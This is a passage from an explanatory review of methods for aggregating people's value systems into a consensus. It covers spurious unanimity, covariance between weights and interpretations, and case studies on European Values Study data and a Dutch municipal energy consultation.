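The problem can get worse in larger groups, because n people produce n² combinations of weights and interpretations, and only n of these pair a person's weights with their own interpretations. In a group of ten citizens with ten values, for example, each citizen might give all their weight to a different value, and think that carrying a gun scores +1 for that value and −1 for the other nine. Every citizen would then judge carrying a gun at +1, the highest possible judgement. But 90 of the 100 combinations give −1, so the averages produce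 a consensus of −0.8.

### The link between weights and interpretations

The size of the error has an exact formula. For any action a,

mean of J(a) = Σ_i (mean of w_i) · (mean of v_i(a)) + Σ_i cov(w_i, v_i(a))

where J(a) is a person's overall judgement and the sums run over the values. The last term is the covariance, which measures how closely weights and scores go together. To calculate it for one value, take each person's distance above or below the average weight, multiply it by their distance above or below the average score, and average the results.

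The formula follows from writing each person's weight as the average weight plus a deviation, and their score as the average score plus a deviation. Multiplying the two gives the product of the averages, the product of the deviations, and two terms that each multiply an average by a deviation. The last two terms disappear when averaged over everyone, because deviations from an average sum to zero.

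In the gun example, citizen 1's weight on security is 0.4 above average and their score is 0.75 above average. Citizen 2 is below average by the same amounts. For each citizen, the product of these two differences is 0.3, so the covariance is 0.3. The covariance for tradition is also 0.3. Adding both covariances to −0.25 gives 0.35, which is what both citizens actually think.

Abia Alonso objected to combining interpretations and preferences separately because the two are related. The covariance measures the part of that relationship lost by averaging them separately. With a shared interpretation, nobody's score deviates from the average, so every covariance is zero. At p = 2 the consensus judgement then equals the mean of the citizens' judgements, which must be positive if all of them are. This is a better argument for the shared-interpretation assumption than the complaint that nobody holds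 the average view.

However, the assumption is stronger than necessary. The covariances are also zero if everyone has the same weights, or if people who care a lot about security interpret it, on average, the same way as those who care little. Positive and negative covariances can also cancel across values. Even if none of these conditions is met, unanimous approval still holds as long as the covariances add up to less than the mean judgement. In the gun example they add up to 0.6, which exceeds the mean judgement of 0.35.

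Unfortunately, we should expect positive covariances exactly when people approve unanimously for different reasons, because someone who thinks an action scores badly for a value can approve of it only if they give that value fairly little weight. The consensus can also approve an action that everyone disapproves of. If every score in the gun example changed sign, both citizens would judge carrying a gun at −0.35, but the consensus would approve it at 0.25.

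The formula also limits the error that small differences in scores can cause. If nobody's score differs from the average by more than e, the error is at most 2e, because one person's deviations in weight never add up to more than 2. If the scores differ from the average by at most 0.05, separate averaging can't overturn a unanimous approval whose mean is above 0.1.

This supports the advice from Abia and colleagues to use personal interpretations when people differ only slightly. Their example is a city with a lot of crime, where preliminary surveys show that residents have similar views on security. When people hold opposite views, as they do about guns, Abia and colleagues recommend universal judgements. These assume a shared interpretation, which people with opposite views are furthest from having. In a later version of the paper, Abia Alonso and colleagues write that people would first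 have to agree on a common definition. In such cases, people therefore need to reach a shared interpretation before aggregation.

### Unanimity when p is not 2

The guarantee at p = 2 depends on the consensus weights being averages. At p = 1 and p = ∞ they need not be any mixture of the citizens' weights, and the unanimity condition can then fail even if everyone accepts the same scores. Here is a case with three citizens and six values, in which the consensus weights come from matching weights:

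| Value | Citizen 1 | Citizen 2 | Citizen 3 | Consensus, p = 1 | Consensus, p = 2 | Consensus, p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| D | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| E | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/6 |

Two citizens care about each of A, B and C, and only one cares about each of D, E and F. The medians, the means and the mid-ranges each happen to sum to 1, so each set is the unique solution for its value of p.

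Suppose carrying a gun scores −0.2 on A, B and C and +1 on D, E and F. Each citizen judges it at (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.2. At p = 1 the consensus gives no weight to D, E and F, the only reasons anyone has for approving, so the consensus score is −0.2.

Now suppose keeping a gun at home scores +0.8 for A, B and C and −1 for D, E and F. Each citizen's judgement is again 0.2. At p = ∞, D, E and F together have half the total weight in the consensus, although no citizen gives them more than a third, so the consensus judgement is −0.1. At p = 2, the consensus judgement of both actions is 0.2, the same as each citizen's.

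Matching judgements is safer when there is only one action and not performing it scores 0, because the consensus judgement is then a median or mid-range of the citizens' judgements and can't be negative if they are all positive. With more actions, the consensus judgement of an action can be negative even when every citizen's is positive. For example, if we add six actions to the context, each of which scores 1 for a different value and 0 for the others, and divide all the scores for the two gun actions by ten, a citizen's judgements of the new actions equal their weights, and these dominate the calculation. Every citizen judges both gun actions at 0.02, but the consensus judgement is −0.02 for carrying a gun when p = 1 and −0.01 for keeping one at home when p = ∞.

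These cases are artificial and don't show how often real weights cause trouble. They do show that a shared interpretation doesn't guarantee unanimity at p = 1 or p = ∞, although it does at p = 2, whichever of the two methods a city uses.

Changing p does not fix the original gun example if the citizens still lack a shared interpretation. With two citizens, the mid-range equals the mean, so p = ∞ gives −0.25 again. At p = 1, every weight and score between the two citizens' own fits equally well, so the consensus judgement could be anything from −1 to 0.5.

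### Whether unanimity deserves respect

Economists found a similar problem in the theory of decisions under uncertainty. In that theory, a person multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good it is, and adds up the results. An overall judgement has the same form, with weights in place of probabilities and scores in place of utilities.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked how a group could combine its members' beliefs and values. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. They also required that the group adopt any belief all its members share and that the procedure guarantee Pareto optimality. They proved that only dictatorial ways of combining beliefs, in which one member's beliefs always become the group's, meet these requirements.

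Aggregating weights and interpretations separately has the same structure, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply. Standard decision theory assumes that an outcome is equally good however it comes about, whereas a person can score an action differently for every value.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) blame the unanimity condition, although a natural response is to blame the group's procedure for overruling everybody. In their example, two gentlemen have arranged a duel, and each is still free to call it off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal, and believes he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At exactly 85%, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 for each of them, so both prefer to fight.

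Averaging the men's beliefs and utilities gives a different answer. On average, they give each man a 50% chance of winning, and each possible death has an average utility of (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. The duel is therefore worth −2, far worse than no duel. The arithmetic is the same as in the gun example, but here it is hard to believe that the averages are wrong and the two men are right. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should forbid it. They also recall a case from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which every expert prefers one option, but their average probabilities and utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the correct answer.

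Gilboa and colleagues keep a weaker condition, which applies only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that society meets this condition exactly when its probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of the individuals' own. So probabilities and utilities can be aggregated separately if society need not respect agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs.

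They call such agreement spurious unanimity, a term from a paper that the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin wrote in 1997 and published much later. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that a shared preference has no moral force of its own. Society needs reasons for what it does, and if it may draw only on its members, it must use their reasons. When those reasons conflict, the Pareto principle doesn't settle which to follow.

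Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rapidly modernising neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening their traditional way of life, which they treasure. Mongin holds that an international organisation shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to fund the bridge.

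This agreement may depend on a factual mistake, as it does in the duel. The two gentlemen can't both have an 85% chance of winning, and an average at least corrects for that. The gun example can be read the same way if the citizens disagree about whether guns prevent violence. But they may disagree about what security is, for example whether it means being able to defend oneself or living among unarmed neighbours. Then neither would have to be mistaken, and the average score wouldn't approximate any fact.

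Mongin anticipates this with a version of the bridge example that involves no uncertainty. Everybody knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The cynics welcome the end of tradition but dislike the convenience, because poor people who are better off will demand more political influence. The sentimentalists welcome the convenience and regret the loss of tradition. Each group cares more about the effect it likes, so both support the bridge. This is very close to the gun example, where the two sides also judge and weight two considerations in opposite ways.

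Mongin doesn't conclude that society should reject the bridge. An observer could still support it, but only by adopting either the cynics' reasons or the sentimentalists'. In the gun case, the same argument undermines the unanimity condition but doesn't support using the averages. An observer who adopted all of either citizen's weights and scores would approve of carrying a gun, at 0.35. The consensus of −0.25 comes from averages that match neither citizen's full set of weights and scores.

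The two sides of this debate also want different things from aggregation. If a consensus should produce the decisions that people's own value systems would produce, as Abia Alonso and colleagues propose, it fails when it rejects an action everyone approves. If it should also give reasons the group can accept, unanimous approval for opposite reasons is not enough. Their framework is meant to do both, since it matches people's judgements of actions but expresses the result as weights on values.

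Research since then has not restored the full unanimity condition. Mongin (2008) blamed the condition for an impossibility result about combining people's answers to logically connected questions, and compared that result to spurious unanimity. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) studied groups that must also update their beliefs rationally as evidence comes in. He found that such groups have to combine values linearly, as a weighted sum, and beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities. Combining the weights geometrically, like beliefs, would not change the gun example. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3 for both values, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes each 0.5, so the consensus is still −0.25.

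### Splitting the labels

Abia Alonso's remedy for disputed values is to replace "security" with private and collective security. Applying it to both labels in the gun example gives four values, and everyone can accept the score for each:

| Value | Score for carrying a gun | Weight, citizen 1 | Weight, citizen 2 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private security | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
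| Collective security | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Custom of going unarmed | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hunting tradition | +0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The consensus judgement is 0.225 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.35, the same as each citizen's own judgement. Splitting works because it keeps each citizen's weights together with their own scores. In this example it also restores unanimity at the other values of p. When the city matches weights, the consensus judgement is 0.35 at p = ∞, and every tied solution at p = 1 gives at least 0.2.

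The new list can also describe people whom the old one could not, such as someone who thinks that a gun protects its owner and endangers the neighbours. The old list had a single value of security, so that person had to combine both opinions into one score. With two values, they can accept both scores and use their weights to express how much each kind of security matters.

The difficulty is that splitting can remove any disagreement. In the extreme case, each citizen has a single value of their own, scored by that citizen's overall judgements, and gives it a weight of 1. A city of a thousand residents would then have a thousand values, and it would satisfy the shared-interpretation assumption however much its residents disagreed. At p = 2, the consensus would be the mean of their judgements. It would not show why anyone approves or disapproves, and the city would have to ask all the residents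 again whenever a new action came up.

If values can be split without limit, the assumption rules nothing out. Abia and colleagues suggest distinguishing as many values as there are clusters of interpretations. Ignoring the small differences within a tight cluster causes only a small error, but somebody still has to decide how tight a cluster should be. The covariance between people's interpretations and their weights offers a more direct test. A city could split a label only when this covariance is large enough that ignoring it might change a decision. Interpretations that differ widely but don't covary with the weights can stay under one label without affecting the consensus judgement at p = 2.

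Each new value also needs a score that everyone accepts, and giving it a new name doesn't ensure that they will agree on one. A gun owner might believe that armed citizens deter criminals, and so reject the score of −1 for collective security. The dispute would then be about the new value instead. Whether two interpretations of a word are really two values is a separate question, and research about fairness helps answer it more than arithmetic does.

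Abia and colleagues mention two other compromises. One is to leave out any value whose interpretations differ by more than a set threshold. In the gun example, the citizens' interpretations of security and tradition differ by the same amount, so a threshold that excluded one value would exclude both, and the consensus would not cover an action that both citizens approve of. The other is to form groups of people with similar interpretations and produce a consensus for each. Here each citizen would be a group of one, and both groups would approve of carrying a gun. This preserves their agreement, but a city that needs a single gun law would still have to combine the groups.

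### Agreement through deliberation

Unlike splitting, which takes people's interpretations as fixed, deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds. Mongin describes a case where this matters even though people already agree. Two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who draws a white ball expects it to be the only one and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is two and both are wrong. Once they hear each other's answers, they can work this out too, and both switch to "even".

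Full agreement on what to do is hard to reach through discussion. In *Two Concepts of Agreement*, List (2002) distinguishes substantive agreement from meta-agreement and discusses how each might help a democracy escape the impossibility results of social choice theory. Two people with a meta-agreement share a view of what is at issue, even if they want different outcomes. For example, they might agree that gun policy is a question of how strict the rules should be, but disagree about how strict.

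Meta-agreement is attractive because it might prevent cycles in majority decisions. Suppose a city is choosing between banning guns, licensing them and letting anyone carry them. A majority could prefer a ban to licensing, another majority licensing to free carrying, and a third majority free carrying to a ban. This can't happen if everyone places the options on the same line from strict to lenient, has a favourite, and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

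According to Abia and colleagues, deliberation can produce meta-agreement on terms and concepts even when people remain divided, and so bring them closer to shared judgements of each value. Their evidence includes work by List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean on deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. Abia and colleagues also warn that deliberation takes time, depends on who turns up, and can push a group towards conformity or more extreme views.

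Ottonelli and Porello (2013), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, argue that meta-agreement is much harder to reach than it seems. Its defenders offer it as an alternative to full consensus, which critics consider too demanding and hostile to pluralism. After setting out all the conditions deliberation would have to meet to make preferences single-peaked through meta-agreement, Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement is also highly demanding and "very inhospitable to pluralism". In the gun example, for both citizens to place the options on a single line for the same reason, citizen 1 would have to stop seeing the question as one of self-defence, or citizen 2 would have to stop seeing it as one of hunting tradition.

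Deliberation may help without creating a meta-agreement. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) reports computer simulations in which rational deliberation tended to bring preferences closer to being single-plateaued, a looser pattern that allows people several equally good favourites. The paper argues that the usual explanation, meta-agreement, doesn't apply to this pattern. Coherent group preferences after a discussion are therefore weak evidence that people have come to understand the issue the same way.

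A meta-agreement would also not be enough for a shared interpretation. Two citizens can agree that the issue is whether guns make people secure, and still disagree on the score for carrying a gun, with one giving it +0.5 and the other −1.

If deliberation did get that far, it might not preserve the citizens' agreement about guns. If both keep their weights but accept citizen 1's scores, citizen 1 still judges carrying a gun at 0.35, but citizen 2 now judges it at −0.85, and the mean is −0.25. If both accept citizen 2's scores, citizen 1 judges it at −0.85 and citizen 2 at 0.35, so the mean is the same. If they meet halfway between their scores, each judges it at −0.25. In all three cases the consensus is the same as separate averaging gave at the start, and the citizens no longer both approve of carrying a gun.

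The two remedies lead to opposite decisions. Splitting the labels gives 0.35, which permits carrying guns, while agreeing on what the labels mean gives −0.25. But the second result depends on the citizens keeping their weights, which may change along with their interpretations. If citizen 2 came to see security as the ability to defend oneself, they might give it far more weight than 0.1. With citizen 1's scores and a weight above two thirds, citizen 2 would again approve of carrying a gun.

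## European countries and a Dutch municipality: aggregating interpretations that differ

In the gun example, separate averaging reversed a unanimous decision, but the numbers were invented. Real data better show how much harm separate averaging does in practice. Lera-Leri and colleagues applied it to a survey of European countries and a Dutch consultation about energy policy, and other researchers have since used both datasets to test alternatives.

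### The two-step method

Lera-Leri and colleagues give each participant a full set of judgement functions and a set of preferences among the values. A participant can be a person or a whole country. The first step looks for the common scores v_i(a) that minimise

Σ_k s_k · Σ_i Σ_a |v_i^k(a) − v_i(a)|^p

where v_i^k(a) is participant k's score for action a under value i, and s_k is that participant's influence. The sum covers the scores for performing and for not performing each action. The second step does the same for the preferences and takes no account of the first.

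Each preference is a comparison between two values. A degree of 0.75 for environmental protection over economic development, for example, is a fairly strong preference for the environment, and 0.5 is indifference. When there are only two values, the two degrees sum to 1, so they can serve as weights.

At p = 2, each step returns an average weighted by participants' influence. At p = ∞, only the largest gap counts, so influence makes no difference.

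The same p can affect each step differently, which is one argument for keeping the steps apart. In the European data, with countries weighted by population, p = 2.5 gives scores closer to the p = ∞ result but preferences closer to the p = 1 result. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to choose p separately for each step.

### Religion, divorce and adoption in 34 countries

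The European Values Study is a large survey run every nine years. Lera-Leri and colleagues used three of its questions to build a value system for each of 34 countries. They stress that they wanted to illustrate the method, not draw conclusions about Europe.

The two values are religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who consider religion important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in the Czech Republic to 0.94 in Georgia. The remaining share is its preference for permissiveness.

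The two actions are adoption by homosexual couples and divorce. The researchers measured opinions on adoption with a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and opinions on divorce with a question about whether it can be justified. Religiosity's score for an action is the average opinion of a country's religious respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1, and permissiveness's score is the average opinion of the other respondents. The survey has no questions about refraining from either action, so the researchers set v− to −v+.

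The consensus depends on p and on whether every country has the same influence or countries count by population. These figures come from the 2022 paper, except for p = 2, which Lera-Leri and colleagues added in 2024:

| | Weight on religiosity | Adoption: religiosity | Adoption: permissiveness | Divorce: religiosity | Divorce: permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence, p = 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 | 0.013 | 0.318 |
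| Equal influence, p = 2 | 0.535 | −0.224 | −0.032 | 0.031 | 0.315 |
| By population, p = 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.123 | 0.503 |
| By population, p = 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | 0.111 | 0.400 |
| Either, p = ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 | 0.029 | 0.234 |

At p = 1, weighting by population reverses the order of the two values. It also makes both scores for adoption positive, raising the overall judgement of adoption from −0.17 to 0.11. Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute this to large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain, which lean towards permissiveness. As p grows, the consensus moves back towards religiosity, because Georgia is the most extreme country.

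Some of these figures are not uniquely determined. When the countries have equal influence, p = 1 gives a median, and the religious share is 0.48 or less in 17 countries and 0.51 or more in the other 17. Any weight between 0.48 and 0.51 fits equally well, so the reported preference for religiosity, at 0.504, could just as well have been a preference for permissiveness.

Ties also occur at p = ∞, which may be why the 2022 paper gives permissiveness's score for divorce as 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. The largest gap between countries is on permissiveness's score for adoption, where Azerbaijan is at −0.85 and Iceland at 0.70, so any consensus score is at least 0.775 from one of them. The consensus score for divorce can then be anything from about −0.01 to 0.32 without being more than 0.775 from any country's score, and both published figures are within that range.

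### How much separate averaging distorts the result

The 2022 paper lists the figures for all 34 countries, which makes it possible to check how much the method loses by ignoring the link between weights and interpretations. Lera-Leri and colleagues did not make this calculation. With the preference degrees as weights, equal influence and p = 2, it gives:

| | Adoption | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the countries' overall judgements | −0.128 | 0.167 |
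| Judgement from separate averages | −0.135 | 0.163 |
| Sum of the covariances | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The distortion is tiny. Weighting countries by population changes the p = 2 judgement of adoption about fifteen times as much, from −0.135 to −0.034. The more important question for the fairness of this consensus is whether countries as different in size as Luxembourg and Germany should count equally.

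However, the sum is small only because two larger numbers nearly cancel. For adoption, the covariance is −0.055 for religiosity and 0.062 for permissiveness. The religiosity covariance is negative because religious people are less favourable to adoption in more religious countries. Non-religious people are also less favourable there, and since those countries give permissiveness less weight, the permissiveness covariance is positive.

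With two values, the sum of the covariances depends only on the gap between the opinions of religious and non-religious people. If that gap were the same everywhere, the sum would be zero. The gap averages 0.19 for adoption and varies so little between countries that the distortion could not have exceeded about 0.02, however the gap was related to religiosity. Citizens who hold opposite views of security are a very different case, so these data don't show that separate averaging is safe in general.

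The way the researchers built the value systems also limits what the check can show. A country's weight on religiosity is its share of religious respondents, and the score is those respondents' average opinion. Multiplying the two and adding the same product for everyone else gives the country's average opinion. In Germany, the calculation for adoption is 0.36 × 0.20 + 0.64 × 0.42 = 0.34. The mean of −0.128 is therefore the average of 34 national averages, which could have been calculated without using values.

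The opinions of religious people are also a weak proxy for what religiosity implies about adoption. Religious Icelanders score adoption at 0.54, higher than non-religious people do in any other country except Norway and Sweden. In Azerbaijan, non-religious people score it at −0.85, slightly lower than religious people do. The two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.98 across the 34 countries. The study's "differences in interpretation" are therefore mostly differences between countries in how people feel about homosexuality, whether or not they are religious. Religious Icelanders and religious Azerbaijanis may understand their faith differently, but the survey did not ask about this.

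### A simple repair

At p = 2, a small change to the first step would remove the distortion completely. Instead of averaging everybody's scores equally, one can count each participant's scores for a value in proportion to the weight they give it:

v_i(a) = Σ_k w_i^k · v_i^k(a) / Σ_k w_i^k

Multiplying this by the average weight on value i gives the average of w_i^k · v_i^k(a), and summing over all values gives the mean of the overall judgements. In the gun example, the score for security becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.35, as does the score for tradition. The consensus approval of carrying a gun is then 0.35, the same as each citizen's.

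For Europe, the repair hardly changes the overall judgements, but it does change the interpretations. Permissiveness's score for adoption changes sign, from −0.03 to 0.10, as does religiosity's score for divorce, from 0.03 to −0.05. The difference matters to a government that wants to report what a value implies, but not to one that wants to know only whether Europeans approve of divorce.

The repair gives people who care about a value more say over what it means. That seems reasonable for religion, where believers presumably know more about what their faith requires. The repair is harder to defend for security if the people who care most about security are also the most frightened. It also doesn't resolve Mongin's objection that people who agree for conflicting reasons have not given society a reason to act.

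### One interpretation for all of Europe

Abia Alonso used the same survey in the dissertation but applied a single interpretation to every country. The data came from the 2017 wave, which had about 60,000 respondents in 36 countries, about 50,000 of whom answered all the necessary questions. Comparing the two aggregation methods required more than two values, so Abia Alonso added liberalism and conservatism, measured by the shares of people who placed themselves on the left or the right of a ten-point political scale. Each country's weights were its four shares, halved so that they sum to 1.

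The scores are the average opinions of each group across Europe, and they apply to everyone:

| | Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Parenting by homosexual couples | −0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.17 |

With these scores, no country can disapprove of divorce by more than 0.01, whatever its weights. Yet in ten of the 34 countries that Lera-Leri and colleagues studied, the average opinion of divorce is negative. Combining the Europe-wide scores with three countries' published weights shows how far the results can be from national opinion:

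| | Divorce: Europe-wide scores | Divorce: national opinion | Parenting: Europe-wide scores | Parenting: national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Poland | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Georgia | 0.12 | −0.49 | −0.18 | −0.70 |

Georgia appears to approve of divorce, although Georgians on average strongly disapprove of it. Georgia's weights can reflect only that the country is religious, and religious Europeans as a whole are neutral about divorce.

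Imposing an interpretation on people is therefore different from finding people who share one. If a researcher averages everyone's scores, applies the averages to everyone and then averages the weights, the arithmetic is the same as in the two-step method at p = 2. The covariances are zero only because the imposed scores don't vary, and people still disagree. Abia Alonso calls the exercise a proof of concept and notes that the survey doesn't fit the dissertation's definition of a value. The dissertation's remedy for differing interpretations would be to split the values, perhaps into several kinds of religiosity, but there is no obvious way to do that with the survey.

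At p = 2, both methods of aggregation give weights of 0.26 for religiosity, 0.24 for permissiveness, 0.24 for liberalism and 0.26 for conservatism. When the calculation matches judgements, however, these are not the only solution, because two actions cannot fix four weights. The weights must sum to 1, which leaves three to find, and Abia Alonso set v− to zero, so there are only two judgements to match. These very different weights all judge divorce at 0.25 and parenting at −0.05:

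| Religiosity | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

This casts doubt on the largest difference Abia Alonso reports. At p = ∞, permissiveness has a weight of 0.215 when the calculation matches weights and 0.090 when it matches judgements, which changes most of the ranking. But the two sets of weights give similar judgements of divorce (0.24 and 0.22) and parenting (−0.06 and −0.07), so much of the difference in weights has almost no effect on the resulting recommendations.

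### Energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân

The Dutch data are closer to the purpose of aggregation because they record individuals' choices among real policies. They come from the 2020 consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân whose written explanations Liscio and colleagues used to test Axies. Policymakers and a panel of 45 citizens drew up six options, and each participant divided 100 points among them.

The organisers read the explanations and identified the five values people mentioned most: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Lera-Leri and colleagues then used 795 individual value systems estimated with a method by Siebert and colleagues. An interpretation here is a grid of five values by six options, with a 1 where the person considers the value relevant to the option and a 0 elsewhere. Unlike a judgement function, it can't represent that an option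 harms a value.

The estimation starts with the same grid for each person, which the researchers drew up from the options themselves. A program then changes each person's grid to fit what that person wrote. If somebody gives points to energy storage and mentions cooperation, which the starting grid marks as irrelevant to storage, the program marks it as relevant. For each value, the program adds up the points the person gave to the options that value is relevant to. It ranks the values by these totals and uses the written explanations to break ties.

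For example, suppose someone gives six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. If cost-effectiveness is relevant to the first four options, it scores 100. If self-determination is relevant only to the first two, it scores 70 and ranks lower.

A person's ranking of the values depends directly on how they interpret them. When they mark a value as relevant to an option they favour, that value also moves up their ranking. Aggregating rankings and interpretations separately ignores this link, which is probably stronger here than in the European data. The published results are averages over all participants, so they don't show how much distortion the link causes.

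At p = 2, the consensus grid gives the share of people who consider each value relevant to each option. The highest share for each option is:

| Option | Mean points | Value most often relevant | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | Leadership | 45.2% |
| Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | Self-determination | 39.6% |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | Nature and landscape | 34.9% |
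| Become the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 | Cost-effectiveness | 12.1% |
| The market decides | 9.39 | Cost-effectiveness | 13.4% |
| Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | Cost-effectiveness | 7.5% |

These pairings make sense, and they give the municipality information that the points alone do not. For instance, people who want large-scale generation in a few places often want to protect the landscape elsewhere.

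The other values of p lose this information. At p = 1, every entry in the grid is 0, because no value is relevant to any option for more than half of the participants. At p = ∞, every entry is 0.5, halfway between the participants' answers of 0 and 1. Whatever the weights, the consensus then gives all six options the same score, 0 at p = 1 and 0.5 at p = ∞, so it can't help the municipality choose.

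The rankings are less badly affected. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness has an average position of 2.14 and nature and landscape 2.53, while the other three values are almost level at about 2.9. At p = 1, the first two tie for first place. At p = ∞, all five values have position 3, because each was ranked first by somebody and last by somebody else.

For the ranking, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest gap from 3 places to 2 and increases the average gap by at most 8%. That could be a reasonable trade-off for including a minority. For the grid, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rises from about 0.09 to 0.5. Everyone is then equally far from the consensus, and nobody's interpretation has affected it.

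### Letting groups keep their own interpretations

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues blame such results on seeking one consensus for everyone. They applied their own method, which gives each group of similar participants its own consensus, to the same two datasets: 876 participants in the Dutch consultation, and 36 European countries.

The calculation represents each participant as a software agent connected to others with similar enough value systems. At every step, an agent moves its scores and weights a little towards those of its connections and a little back towards its own starting point. A connection breaks when the distance between two agents exceeds either one's limit, and new connections form between agents that have come close. The pull towards the starting point weakens over time, so the members of each connected group end up with identical value systems.

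Nobody asked the Dutch residents or the European countries how far they were willing to compromise. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of participants and gave everyone the same limit, based on the first, second or third quartile of those distances or on the maximum:

| Limit | Groups in the Dutch data | Groups in the European data |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
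| Second quartile | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | Not run |

The researchers prefer the second quartile for the Dutch data, because eight groups are easier to interpret than 45 and fit people almost as well. Becoming a major energy supplier, the option with the fewest points overall, ranks first in one group and last in another. They suggest that the municipality could propose different policies in areas where different groups predominate, but the groups are based on people's values, not where they live. The tightest limit produced one large group and many small ones, often with a single member.

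In the European data, the second quartile separates a mostly western group from a mostly eastern one that also includes Italy and Portugal. They agreed on these scores:

| | Adoption: religiosity | Adoption: permissiveness | Divorce: religiosity | Divorce: permissiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly western group | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Mostly eastern group | −0.62 | −0.38 | −0.37 | 0.15 |

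(The paper's discussion attributes the higher scores to the more religious group, but the figures for individual countries show that they belong to the western one.)

Two groups represent Denmark and Georgia much better than one European average does. But −0.37 is a surprisingly low score for divorce under religiosity. Of the 34 countries in Lera-Leri and colleagues' data, only Armenia and Georgia have a lower one. The explanation is in the way the method measures a participant's satisfaction with an agreement, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call utility. For each score, it is

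−((x − x_k) / (1 − w_k))²

where x is the group's score, x_k is the participant's own and w_k is the participant's weight on the value. The division makes people more sensitive about values they care about. The score that maximises the group's total utility is an average in which each participant counts in proportion to 1/(1 − w_k)².

Georgia's weight on religiosity is 0.94, so it counts 1/0.06² = 278 times. Italy's weight is 0.66, so it counts 1/0.34² = 8.7 times. Georgia therefore has about 32 times as much influence as Italy on what religiosity means, although its weight is only 1.4 times as large. In the gun example, if the two citizens formed one group, the same formula would give a score of 0.48 for both values, so the group would approve of carrying a gun. The method is less likely than plain averaging to overrule people who agree for different reasons, but it gives a great deal of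 influence to whoever cares most about a single value.

### Whether the utility gains mean anything

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method substantially improves individual utilities compared with a single consensus. This follows largely from how they measure utility, which is highest, at zero, when the agreement exactly matches the participant's starting point and falls with distance from it.

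If a group chooses the agreement with the highest total utility, splitting the group in two can never lower that total, because each half can keep the old agreement or find a better one for its own members. If the splitting continues until everyone is alone, each person's utility reaches its maximum, but no agreement between people remains.

The comparison also favours the new method because the researchers graded the two-step method's results by a measure that divides by 1 − w_k, although that method minimises an ordinary distance without the division. They compared their method only with the p = 1 and p = ∞ versions, although p = 2, which also works with squared gaps, would have been the closest competitor.

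The number of groups needed for a good fit is more informative. In the European data, going from one group to two cuts the average distance between members' scores by over a third, from 0.84 to 0.52, and between their weights by half, from 0.33 to 0.16. This is evidence of two real camps, though dividing almost any population at the right place would reduce these distances somewhat.

Utility also leaves out the drawback of not having a common decision. A Dutch resident in a group of one has perfect utility, but the municipality still has to choose an energy policy, and the method doesn't specify how much that resident's view should count. A fairer test could combine the groups' recommendations into a single policy and check whether residents are closer to it than to the one based on a single consensus.

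### Learning a common interpretation

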